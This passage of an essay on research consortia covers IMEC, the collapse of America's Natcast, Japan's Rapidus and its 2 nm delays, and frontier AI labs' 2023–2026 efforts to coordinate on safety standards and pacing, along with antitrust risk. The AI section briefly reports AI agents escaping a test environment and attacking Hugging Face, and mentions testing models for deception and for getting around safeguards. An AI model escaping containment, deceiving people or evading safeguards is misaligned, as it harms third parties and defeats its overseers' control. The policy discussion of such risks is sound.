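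IMEC's research can also take a long time to reach a factory. In 2006 IMEC received one of the first complete EUV machines, and TSMC sent a researcher to Leuven to work with it. TSMC ordered a development machine for delivery in 2013 and began mass production with EUV in 2019, 13 years after its researcher arrived. Shivakumar calls IMEC's part in the technology crucial, but Intel, IBM, TSMC and the German lens maker Zeiss also made major contributions. IMEC can show that a method works and find many of its faults, but a chipmaker still has to make the method reliable and cheap in its own factory.

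### The American version

A US defence law for 2021 required the Commerce Department to create a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a public-private consortium that would research advanced chips and build prototypes. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for the center and related research programmes. The department decided that an independent non-profit should run the center, and its officials helped set up Natcast for that purpose.

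In *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, an article for the American Institute of Physics, Zhang (2025) reports that some of the people involved in the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) cited IMEC as an inspiration. They hoped that Natcast, the nonprofit created to run the NSTC, would eventually support itself and that its independence would protect long-term research from annual budget decisions. In 11 months, 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined the NSTC.

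Natcast planned three research sites. It awarded $825 million for the first, an EUV laboratory in Albany, New York, at the complex where Sematech had spent its last years. The second, in Arizona, would build prototypes, and the third, in California, would support chip design. Paying members would be able to use the facilities, join shared research and apply for funding.

The Commerce Department first awarded Natcast up to $6.3 billion and later raised the total to $7.4 billion. Spread evenly over Natcast's ten-year agreement, the annual amount would have been about three times what governments gave IMEC in 2023. IMEC had started with far less public money and taken about a decade to earn half its revenue from other sources. It would lose about a sixth of its revenue if Flanders stopped paying, whereas Natcast relied on the Commerce Department for almost all its funding and could not survive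 without it.

### Why Commerce cut Natcast off

On August 25, 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, wrote to Natcast that its agreement with the government was void. A federal agency needs specific permission from Congress to set up a corporation "to act as an agency", and he argued that the law creating the NSTC gave no such permission. The Justice Department agreed in a published opinion. Zhang reports that the department had informally told the Biden administration the plan was legal, but now said its earlier reasoning was flawed.

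Lutnick also complained that Natcast was full of former Biden officials and beyond democratic control. The previous administration had signed the ten-year agreement four days before leaving office. The agreement required annual payments and limited the government's right to end it.

In a letter to members that September, Natcast replied that Commerce approved its budget, reviewed its work every week and had to approve the release of money for major projects. That answers much of the complaint about control but not the legal one, because closer direction by Commerce made Natcast look more like a government agency that Congress had not authorized.

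The law was probably not the only reason. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Commerce officials said they had changed the NSTC to match the new administration's priorities. In December 2025 the officials gave the same reason for ending a $285 million award to the chipmakers' Semiconductor Research Corporation, which had already signed up more than 100 members for a new institute on computer simulations of chip factories. Zhang's sources said Commerce had been holding up Natcast's research, awards and facilities since the start of the Trump administration, months before Lutnick's letter.

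Natcast dismissed its staff and stopped work in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid but lost $64.1 million to closing costs such as leases. GAO estimated that the change also resulted in the loss of at least two years of planning.

### Grants to single companies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, now takes proposals for chip research directly, a method its staff described as "venture capital-style". A company asks for at least $10 million and may have to give the government shares, royalties or rights to its inventions. In April 2026, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) also allowed the government to invest in companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that the companies would not have to spend this money on any particular research project.

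By July 2026 the Department of Commerce had awarded $900 million to three companies, all of which agreed to give it shares. One of them, xLight, is getting $150 million to develop a new light source for EUV machines. That month the department announced plans to give seven more companies $874 million, including up to $300 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. In November it completed an award of up to $38 million to the quantum computing company Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

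Taking shares in companies can put money into products sooner and may earn taxpayers a profit. The government took a stake in Intel in August 2025 as part of a deal over factory subsidies, and by July 2026 the stake's value had risen from $8.9 billion to about $44.6 billion. But the government's shares gain most when a company keeps the benefit of its research, while a consortium exists to spread that benefit among rivals. If xLight succeeds, other companies may have to buy its light source or develop their own. The Albany laboratory would have let many companies work with the same EUV machines.

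The NSTC still formally exists. Under an April 2026 charter, Commerce runs it directly, and its members are supposed to include companies, the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation. A month later, Commerce officials told GAO that they had not yet contacted any of the three agencies. GAO recommended a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to write one. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many companies had spent years helping to plan Natcast and might not take part again.

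## Rapidus, a chipmaker owned by many firms and the state

While American officials were planning Natcast, Japan's government began paying one new company, Rapidus, to develop the most advanced chips and then manufacture them. The government had already sponsored a long series of research consortia, but they did not stop the decline of Japanese chipmaking. In *Chips in Japan*, Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong (2025) put Japan's share of the world market at more than half around 1988 and less than a tenth in 2023.

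### The consortia of the 1990s and 2000s

Japan's chipmakers and MITI returned to joint research in the mid-1990s, when Korean companies were catching up in memory chips. MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001 and continued to add projects. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, describes more than a dozen organisations and programmes, including these:

| Project | Started | Participants | Aim |
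|---|---|---|---|
| Selete | 1996 | Ten chipmakers at first | Test machines and processes for 300 mm wafers |
| ASET | 1996 | 41 companies by about 2000, including suppliers | Develop lithography and other basic technology |
| Asuka | 2001 | 12 chipmakers | Develop manufacturing methods for the 65 nm node |
| MIRAI | 2001 | 25 companies, about 20 universities and a government institute | Develop materials and methods for the 45 nm node |
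| HALCA | 2001 | 14 companies | Make small batches of many kinds of chip efficiently |
| ASPLA | 2002 | Ten chipmakers | Agree on a standard process for the 90 nm node |
| EUVA | 2002 | Ten companies, including Canon and Nikon | Develop EUV lithography machines |

The government paid almost $370 million over five years for ASET's research and required it to publish the results. Selete, which its member firms financed, then tested some of those results for use in factories. One of ASET's managers explained at a symposium recorded by the National Academies that ASET did part of its work at common research centres and part at "satellite" laboratories, where a single member used its own building and staff.

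In 1999 almost 80 percent of managers at Selete's member firms rated its timing, efficiency and results acceptable, which a speaker at the symposium called "not bad, but maybe an easy path". But only 8 percent of engineers approved of the research on drawing circuits directly onto wafers with electron beams, a technology which half the teams in the joint laboratory of 1976 had worked on.

ASPLA had more trouble. Its president said at the end of 2003 that companies were ready to introduce their own 90 nm processes and would probably do so before anyone agreed on a standard. METI also wanted a common process for the next node, which it calculated would save each company 10 billion yen a year in research. Company representatives replied that they might still develop their own, even at a much higher cost.

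EUVA was trying to catch up with foreign companies. In 2003 its experimental light source produced 0.6 watts, while a commercial EUV machine would need at least 110. Cymer, an American company, had already reported nearly 60. Canon and Nikon eventually gave up on EUV, so Rapidus has had to buy its machine from ASML. But Negrine and colleagues credit a government-funded EUV project in Tsukuba with strengthening Japanese makers of masks, wafers and light-sensitive coatings. These companies still supply EUV factories around the world. As at Sematech, the suppliers seem to have gained more from joint research than the chipmakers did.

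### Why they did not restore Japan's position

Companies were still reluctant to share their best people and proprietary knowledge, according to Negrine and colleagues. Sigurdson thought the choice of members mattered too. American and European consortia mixed chipmakers with toolmakers and materials suppliers, while most Japanese ones took in one kind of company at a time. The Japanese consortia also had few members that designed the products the chips went into, so a group of chipmakers could improve a process without learning whether customers wanted the chips.

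Better research would probably not have been enough. The industry was splitting into fabless companies, which design chips, and foundries, which manufacture them for others. Japan's large electronics firms continued to do both, for a wide range of chips. Some also manufactured for fabless companies, but they asked for details of the designs, which customers feared they would copy. TSMC's charter barred it from designing chips or selling them under its own name, so its customers had less to fear. A research consortium could not solve this problem for the Japanese firms, because it arose from their selling chips of their own.

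Japanese chipmakers also had less money to invest. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* points to stagnant sales of digital products in Japan as a cause. Banks lent less after the country's asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, while companies in South Korea and Taiwan were spending far more on equipment.

Negrine and colleagues also blame the joint projects for standardizing technology and weakening competition. This seems implausible for the later consortia, since ASPLA's members would not adopt a standard when the ministry asked them to. Japanese firms did make many of the same products, but the government had been trying to persuade them to specialize.

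Merging the firms was not easy either. Hitachi and NEC combined their memory businesses in Elpida, and Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric combined other chip businesses in Renesas. Negrine and colleagues write that Japan's merged chip companies often kept acting like separate companies or reportedly lacked strong leadership.

### A new company instead of another consortium

Eight companies founded Rapidus in 2022: Denso, Kioxia, MUFG Bank, NEC, NTT, SoftBank, Sony and Toyota. Together they invested 7.3 billion yen. They wanted to manufacture 2 nm logic chips by 2027, although the most advanced logic chips Japanese factories made in 2022 were about 40 nm.

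By February 2026 Rapidus had 32 private investors, nine of them banks. Others are potential suppliers of equipment or materials, such as Canon, Fujifilm and JX Advanced Metals, or potential customers, such as Toyota, Honda and Fujitsu. Kioxia and Sony make chips, but they specialize in flash memory and image sensors, which Rapidus does not plan to make. Most of the cooperation is therefore vertical, whereas the VLSI project brought together five firms that made the same products.

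None of Rapidus's eight founders had a process recipe for 2 nm logic chips, so none had to contribute one. This removes much of the distrust that troubled earlier consortia. Rapidus adds a chipmaker to the market, and no company had to fold its existing business into it, as a merger would have required. Toyota and Honda, for example, still compete in cars.

Rapidus shares less with its shareholders than a consortium shares with its members. Members of Selete could take a tested process back to their own factories, whereas Rapidus keeps its process, though its shareholders can buy its chips and may earn a profit. METI supports joint research separately, through the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center, which opened in December 2022 to companies, universities and foreign partners.

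Rapidus is a foundry, so it does not sell chips of its own design. This should reassure fabless customers that once distrusted Japanese manufacturers, though perhaps not completely, because some of its shareholders, including Sony and Fujitsu, design chips.

Rapidus has to sell its chips for more than they cost to make, whereas a research consortium can meet its technical targets and close without anyone buying the result, as ICOT did.

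### Learning to make a 2 nm chip

The voltage on a transistor's gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In very small transistors, some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, which wastes power. Earlier advanced chips reduced the leak by making the channel a thin upright fin, with the gate on three sides. A 2 nm transistor uses a "gate-all-around" design instead. Its channel is a stack of flat silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, so it controls the current better. This design is difficult to make, partly because the gate material has to fill the tiny gaps between the sheets evenly.

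Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM, which had developed it in Albany, New York. The process had worked in a research laboratory, but no one had used it to make chips for customers, because IBM no longer mass-produces chips. IBM's Japanese subsidiary bought shares in Rapidus in February 2026.

By June 2025 Rapidus had sent about 150 engineers to IBM for training, and about half had returned to Japan to prepare for production, according to The Japan News' *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). IBM later had about ten engineers in Hokkaido. The engineers returning from IBM all went to Rapidus's factory, unlike the VLSI project's secondees, who went back to five rival firms.

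Rapidus was also hiring 30 to 40 engineers a month in early 2025. Its chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, said in The Japan News' *Mass Production of Rapidus Advanced Semiconductors From 2027* (2025) that most of them had worked in the industry when Japan made about half the world's chips. Someone who entered the industry at 25 in 1985 turned 65 in 2025, so Rapidus cannot rely on this generation for long. Higashi expected a severe staff shortage, and Rapidus was helping universities write a training curriculum.

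The factory is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Jacobs reports in *Japan wants back into the chip race* that planners chose the site for its reliable water and power and its relatively low earthquake risk, since vibration disturbs lithography machines. Rapidus opened a pilot line there in April 2025.

Most chip factories process wafers one at a time at some steps and in batches at others. Rapidus plans to process them one at a time throughout, so that wafers do not wait for a batch to fill and engineers can measure the result of each step and adjust the settings for the next wafer. Two decades earlier, HALCA, whose staff included a researcher from Toyota, had looked for faster ways to make small batches.

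Rapidus promises to finish an order in 50 days, or 15 for a rush order, compared with up to 120 at a conventional factory, according to the Russian trade site MForum (2026). If a company has to make and correct three test versions of a chip before selling it, manufacturing them would take 150 days at 50 days each, rather than 360 at 120 days each. The chip could then go on sale seven months sooner, and a company designing AI chips might pay more for that. Rapidus may have to charge more, because it processes wafers one at a time, and a machine that does this can process fewer in an hour than one that handles batches.

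### Who pays for Rapidus

The founders put in enough money to set up a company but not to build a factory. The state has paid for most of the work since fiscal year 2022 through research and development subsidies. In April 2024 it approved $3.9 billion (about 590 billion yen), according to Nussey's *Le Japon approuve des subventions de 3,9 milliards de dollars*. By July 2025 the government had allocated at least 1.72 trillion yen.

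Rapidus (2026) announced that it raised 267.6 billion yen in February 2026 by selling shares to a government agency and the 32 companies. The agency bought another 150 billion yen of shares in June, which brought the company's capital to 424.95 billion yen (Rapidus, 2026).

| Date | Investor | Amount (billion yen) | Share of total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Eight founders | 7.3 | 2 percent |
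| February 2026 | 32 companies, including the founders | 167.6 | 39 percent |
| February 2026 | Government agency | 100 | 24 percent |
| June 2026 | Government agency | 150 | 35 percent |

The state has therefore provided 59 percent of the capital, but under the February deal it initially held only about 10 percent of the votes, as Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* reported. Most of its shares carry no votes, but the government can convert them and take majority control if Rapidus gets into financial trouble. It also has "golden shares", which let it veto major decisions. This arrangement gives the managers considerable freedom while the company is solvent, but private shareholders could lose control just when they most disagree with the government.

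Public support has grown well beyond the subsidies of 2025. In November 2026 the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻* (2 nm Technology Reportedly Stuck), put the government's commitments at more than 2 trillion yen. A month later, ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026) reported about 3 trillion yen, which probably includes money planned for later years. METI was also considering guaranteeing 550 billion yen of loans, to be used if the market changed unexpectedly.

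If the larger figure is right, the state is providing about 17 yen for every yen that private shareholders have invested, whereas it paid less than half the cost of the VLSI project. Estimates of what Rapidus needs to reach mass production range from 4 to 5 trillion yen, so even with 3 trillion from the state it would need roughly another 1 to 2 trillion from investors and banks.

### Progress to December 2026

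On July 10, 2025, Rapidus confirmed that its first 2 nm transistors worked. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, presented this as a major milestone. It showed that the machines and basic manufacturing steps were functioning, but a useful chip needs billions of such transistors, correctly wired together.

The next test was SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Each SRAM cell stores one bit and normally has six transistors. A block that stores 256 kilobytes needs about 2.1 million cells, or 12.6 million transistors, not counting the circuits that read and write the data. If one cell in a million is faulty, the block will have about two bad cells on average. Chipmakers build SRAM early because its repeated pattern makes small defects easy to find.

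Rapidus was supposed to demonstrate working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026 but had not done so by November, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also said the company was struggling with dust in its cleanroom. The report did not specify whether individual cells were failing or only large groups of them, which would be a less basic problem. Rapidus replied that it still intended to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 but would not discuss technical details.

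On December 3 Rapidus confirmed that some of its chips would be late. Their mass production will begin in the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company had wanted a single process design kit for all its customers, containing the rules and measurements that designers need to check whether a factory can make their chip. It now plans a standard kit for uses such as cars and robots, and a high-performance kit for AI data centres. It expects to deliver the standard kit in early 2027 and the high-performance one around 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年* (Bottleneck in Catching Up With TSMC).

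Rapidus explained that advances in AI had led potential customers to ask for more. That may be true, but the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had also found that Rapidus had not settled on methods for stable production and was behind in improving its memory cells. These problems suggest that Rapidus would have struggled to keep to its schedule even if customers had asked for nothing new. Nikkei expected yields to take time to improve after production began.

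The delay affects the chips most likely to bring in large orders. Rapidus will probably make only small quantities of the standard chips at first. It plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month and increase to about 25,000 a month one year later. In February 2026 Koike said the company was talking to more than 60 potential customers, though a company can discuss a design for years without placing an order.

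### Can it compete with TSMC?

The only other companies that make chips this advanced are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could cut off supplies to Japan's car and electronics makers. A Japanese foundry would reduce that risk and give its customers another supplier to bargain with. It would also be close to Japan's strong equipment and materials companies.

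Rapidus has never produced chips commercially, and it is trying to skip several generations of chip technology that its competitors spent decades working through. IBM's technology, engineers who trained in Albany and a factory with no old machines helped it produce a transistor quickly. The SRAM trouble suggests that these advantages are less useful for the next stage, when engineers have to find out why thousands of nearly identical wafers turn out slightly different.

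TSMC has been producing 2 nm chips for Apple in stable quantities since the summer of 2026. If Rapidus starts making high-performance chips in April 2028, the earliest date its new schedule allows, it will be nearly two years behind. TSMC will also have learned from making far more wafers. Sematech had trouble learning from its factory because it sold nothing, and Rapidus will have a milder version of this problem if its first orders are small.

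Rapidus says it does not need to match TSMC's volume. It plans to serve customers that want small orders quickly, beginning with only five to ten of them, according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, doubted that faster production would be enough and said Rapidus also needed to offer more advanced technology. Rapidus also claims that its process fits about 237 million transistors into a square millimetre, almost the same as TSMC's, but a dense design is of little use until the factory can make it with a good yield.

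Private investors have been cautious. The 32 companies invested an average of 5.2 billion yen each in February 2026, less than the roughly 8 billion yen that each of the five firms in the VLSI project paid in the 1970s, when a yen bought more. Together they still invested about 23 times as much as the founders had in 2022, so the working transistor seems to have raised investors' confidence. But they invested before the news about SRAM and the delay.

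Two of the founders, Sony and Denso, have invested more elsewhere. They put about $850 million into a factory that TSMC opened in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in 2024, around four-fifths of what all 32 companies put into Rapidus in February. The Kumamoto factory makes older kinds of chip, which Sony and Denso needed immediately and TSMC already knew how to produce. The government offered up to 1.2 trillion yen for that factory and a second one nearby, far less than it may spend on Rapidus.

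Japan can reasonably pay for both Rapidus and TSMC's existing factory in Japan, because that factory does not make 2 nm chips and a company based in Taiwan does not give Japan the same independence as a domestic one. But METI has also secured a promise from TSMC to upgrade its technology in Japan, which would give Rapidus a stronger competitor at home. Negrine and colleagues found no independent study of whether the benefits of Rapidus justify its cost.

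Rapidus wants its operations to bring in more cash than they use by fiscal 2029, and to go public around fiscal 2031. Both goals depend on large orders for AI chips that it can no longer expect to mass-produce before April 2028. If the company runs short of money in the meantime, the government can convert its shares and take control, but it would still have to find customers for the chips.

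## Rival AI labs begin to coordinate, 2023 to 2026

Rapidus depends on public money. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly asked governments for things other than funding. Several want an official body to test new models, and Anthropic also wants permission to talk with its rivals about slowing down.

The labs have pooled very little research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members compare safety practices and, under an agreement announced in 2025, warn one another about weaknesses in their models and attempts to misuse them. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

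The Forum's closest equivalent to a research consortium is a fund that pays outside researchers to study AI safety. Forum members and several charities started it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, whereas Sematech had about $200 million a year. The Forum has no joint laboratory, and its members do their safety research in-house.

### A standards body for frontier AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain for the Council on Foreign Relations.

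Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose a set of benchmark tests and treat any model that scored above a threshold as a frontier model. Its developer would submit it up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

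Labs would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a lab could release it in the United States. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough, but he didn't say who would decide this or how much the labs would slow down.

The labs would pay most of the cost, and the money would fund tests rather than new research. Sematech's members also agreed on common tests, but they used them on machines they bought from suppliers. An AI lab would hand over its own unreleased product to be judged by standards its competitors had helped write.

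The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day or so. TechCentral links their enthusiasm to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model a month earlier, which had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. A predictable test would be easier to plan around. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

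Bloomberg reported that the SEC, a financial regulator, would oversee the new body. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it.

The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, but the labs continued without it. OpenAI announced on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

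Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). At the time of these reports, the Authority was still a plan, and the labs had not settled what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

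Without federal supervision, the Authority would be much weaker than FINRA. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, so a broker that dislikes its rules can't simply leave. An AI lab could refuse to join the Authority, or leave whenever its standards became expensive to meet.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei went further than Hassabis in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He wanted the labs to slow down immediately, for two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which made progress much faster. And in July, OpenAI had lost control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of them escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

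Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous models. By 2026, researchers had capable models to study. He argued that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if the labs used the time for safety research.

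His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab and check whether it keeps its safety promises. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do it too.

A lab can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, but those evaluators may not be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large has a reason not to upset its client, although accountants who audit public companies have the same conflict of interest.

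Amodei also wants labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limit how fast they develop more capable models. Holland & Knight write that such a pacing agreement might restrict how much computing power labs use for training, how they structure training runs, and how they use AI to improve AI. The labs could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its lab developed it further.

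Finally, he wants the United States and its allies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A common system of testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI systems harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

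In November, Amodei put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development and the use of AI to improve itself. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. A law would bind labs that refused to cooperate, and the labs would not have to agree among themselves to slow down. Such an agreement is the part of his September plan most likely to break antitrust law.

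### What governments have convened

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Officials met the companies again in December to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will stop their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They promised to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

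These deadlines concern how each company supervises itself. No company has to share research with a rival or delay a model. The auditors may make future agreements easier to check, but the companies choose and pay the auditors.

In November six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that malfunction. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the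 commitments.

Britain has tried to bring the labs together without imposing rules. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offered in October to help developers work out best practices that could later become formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute stressed that it was not trying to mandate anything. Representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia later attended the launch of ten principles for responsible AI, which the Ditchley Foundation drew up after a meeting hosted by King Charles. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to turn growing concern into a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

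| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Pools research? | Sets common standards? | Limits the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | A little, through a fund for outside researchers | Shares best practices | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | No | Yes | Only in an emergency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | No | Yes | Not in the reported plan |
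| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators have started at Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed, with deadlines from December 31 | No | Each company sets its own | No |
| Paris call | Signed by six governments and ten companies | No | Promises them | No, apart from shutting down faulty systems |

The labs have mostly agreed on how to examine finished or nearly finished models. Each still pays for and owns its research, so none of these arrangements is a research consortium like Sematech.

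### Why an agreement to slow down is risky

Under American antitrust law, a simple agreement between competitors to make less of a product is normally illegal per se, as is an agreement to charge more for it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as a limit on output, because "output" can include a product's quality and the speed at which firms improve it.

Suppose two labs each have a better model ready in March and agree to delay release until September to allow more testing. Ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and use the old models for another six months. If a court found that the delay made each subscription worth $2 a month less, the subscribers' total loss would be $120 million, which treble damages would raise to $360 million.

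The labs would reply that the delay protected the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Holland & Knight therefore doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court saw purely as a limit on output.

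A court might apply the rule of reason instead if the delay was a necessary part of a wider safety project. The labs would still have to explain how customers gained, because a benefit to safety is not the same as a benefit to competition. They might argue that fewer people would buy AI services if they thought the models were dangerous.

The features that make a pause effective also make it look worse in court. Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Lawfare points out that competitors who put these terms in writing would have a detailed agreement about when to release or withhold products. A vague promise to be careful is legally safer, but no lab could tell whether its rivals were keeping it.

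### Why joint safety research is easier to defend

When labs study a safety problem together, they produce knowledge that each might not have funded alone, and each can still release its models whenever it likes. Holland & Knight think a court would look much more favourably on labs that "jointly invest in safety research while independently determining our development timelines" than on labs that promise to slow down together. The 1984 Act would also limit damages for many kinds of joint research, but not for a promise to delay each lab's own products.

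Labs already have a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about cyberattacks. A warning that criminals are using a certain trick reveals nothing about a firm's prices or plans. An article on Mondaq suggests that labs could treat information about weaknesses in models, misuse, safety incidents and defences in much the same way. It describes discussions of training budgets, new capabilities and release dates as much riskier under antitrust law.

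The two kinds of information are hard to separate. Researchers who test a rival's unreleased model properly have to see what it can do, and can probably guess from its condition how soon it will go on sale. According to Lawfare, legal uncertainty is likely to be greater when labs share unreleased models or private safety research. An independent tester that reported only the safety results would reduce this problem, which is one argument for a body like the one Hassabis proposed.

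A checkpoint, a test that labs all require a model to pass before release, has features of both a safety standard and a pacing agreement. If the test takes six months, it delays every model by six months. The test would be easier to defend as a safety standard if the labs chose it because it found real faults, let any lab pass it as quickly as it could, and left the decision to release with each company. A test designed to take a fixed amount of time would be hard to distinguish from an agreement to wait.

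Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may stop labs from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit. A lab's lawyers have a reason to be cautious, since the lab would bear the cost of a lawsuit but receive only part of the benefit of safer AI.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

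On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the labs illegally agreed to slow down and that this made their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is what the labs' leaders wrote in public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global slowdown.

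The plaintiffs accept that any lab may slow down on its own. They also don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). That concession weakens their use of the July statement, which was largely a request for government action.

The plaintiffs will also have to prove that the labs made an agreement rather than merely expressing the same opinion. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but his specific promise was to admit independent evaluators, which does not by itself delay a model. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, which suggests he did not think the labs had already arranged them. Private messages between the companies could reveal an agreement. On the public record, the lawsuit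 looks weak, but it may still discourage labs from meeting to discuss the subject.

### Does anyone need a waiver?

Amodei had expected the legal problem. He suggested that the government could mediate discussions between labs, or stay out of them and issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start reassuring the public.

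The two men disagree less than it seems. OpenAI can bring in evaluators, test its models more thoroughly or postpone a release without anyone's permission. Amodei wanted the waiver for discussions about coordination, where the legal risk is much greater. Neither has published proposed waiver text, so it is unclear whether "safety conversations" would include agreements on how much computing power to use.
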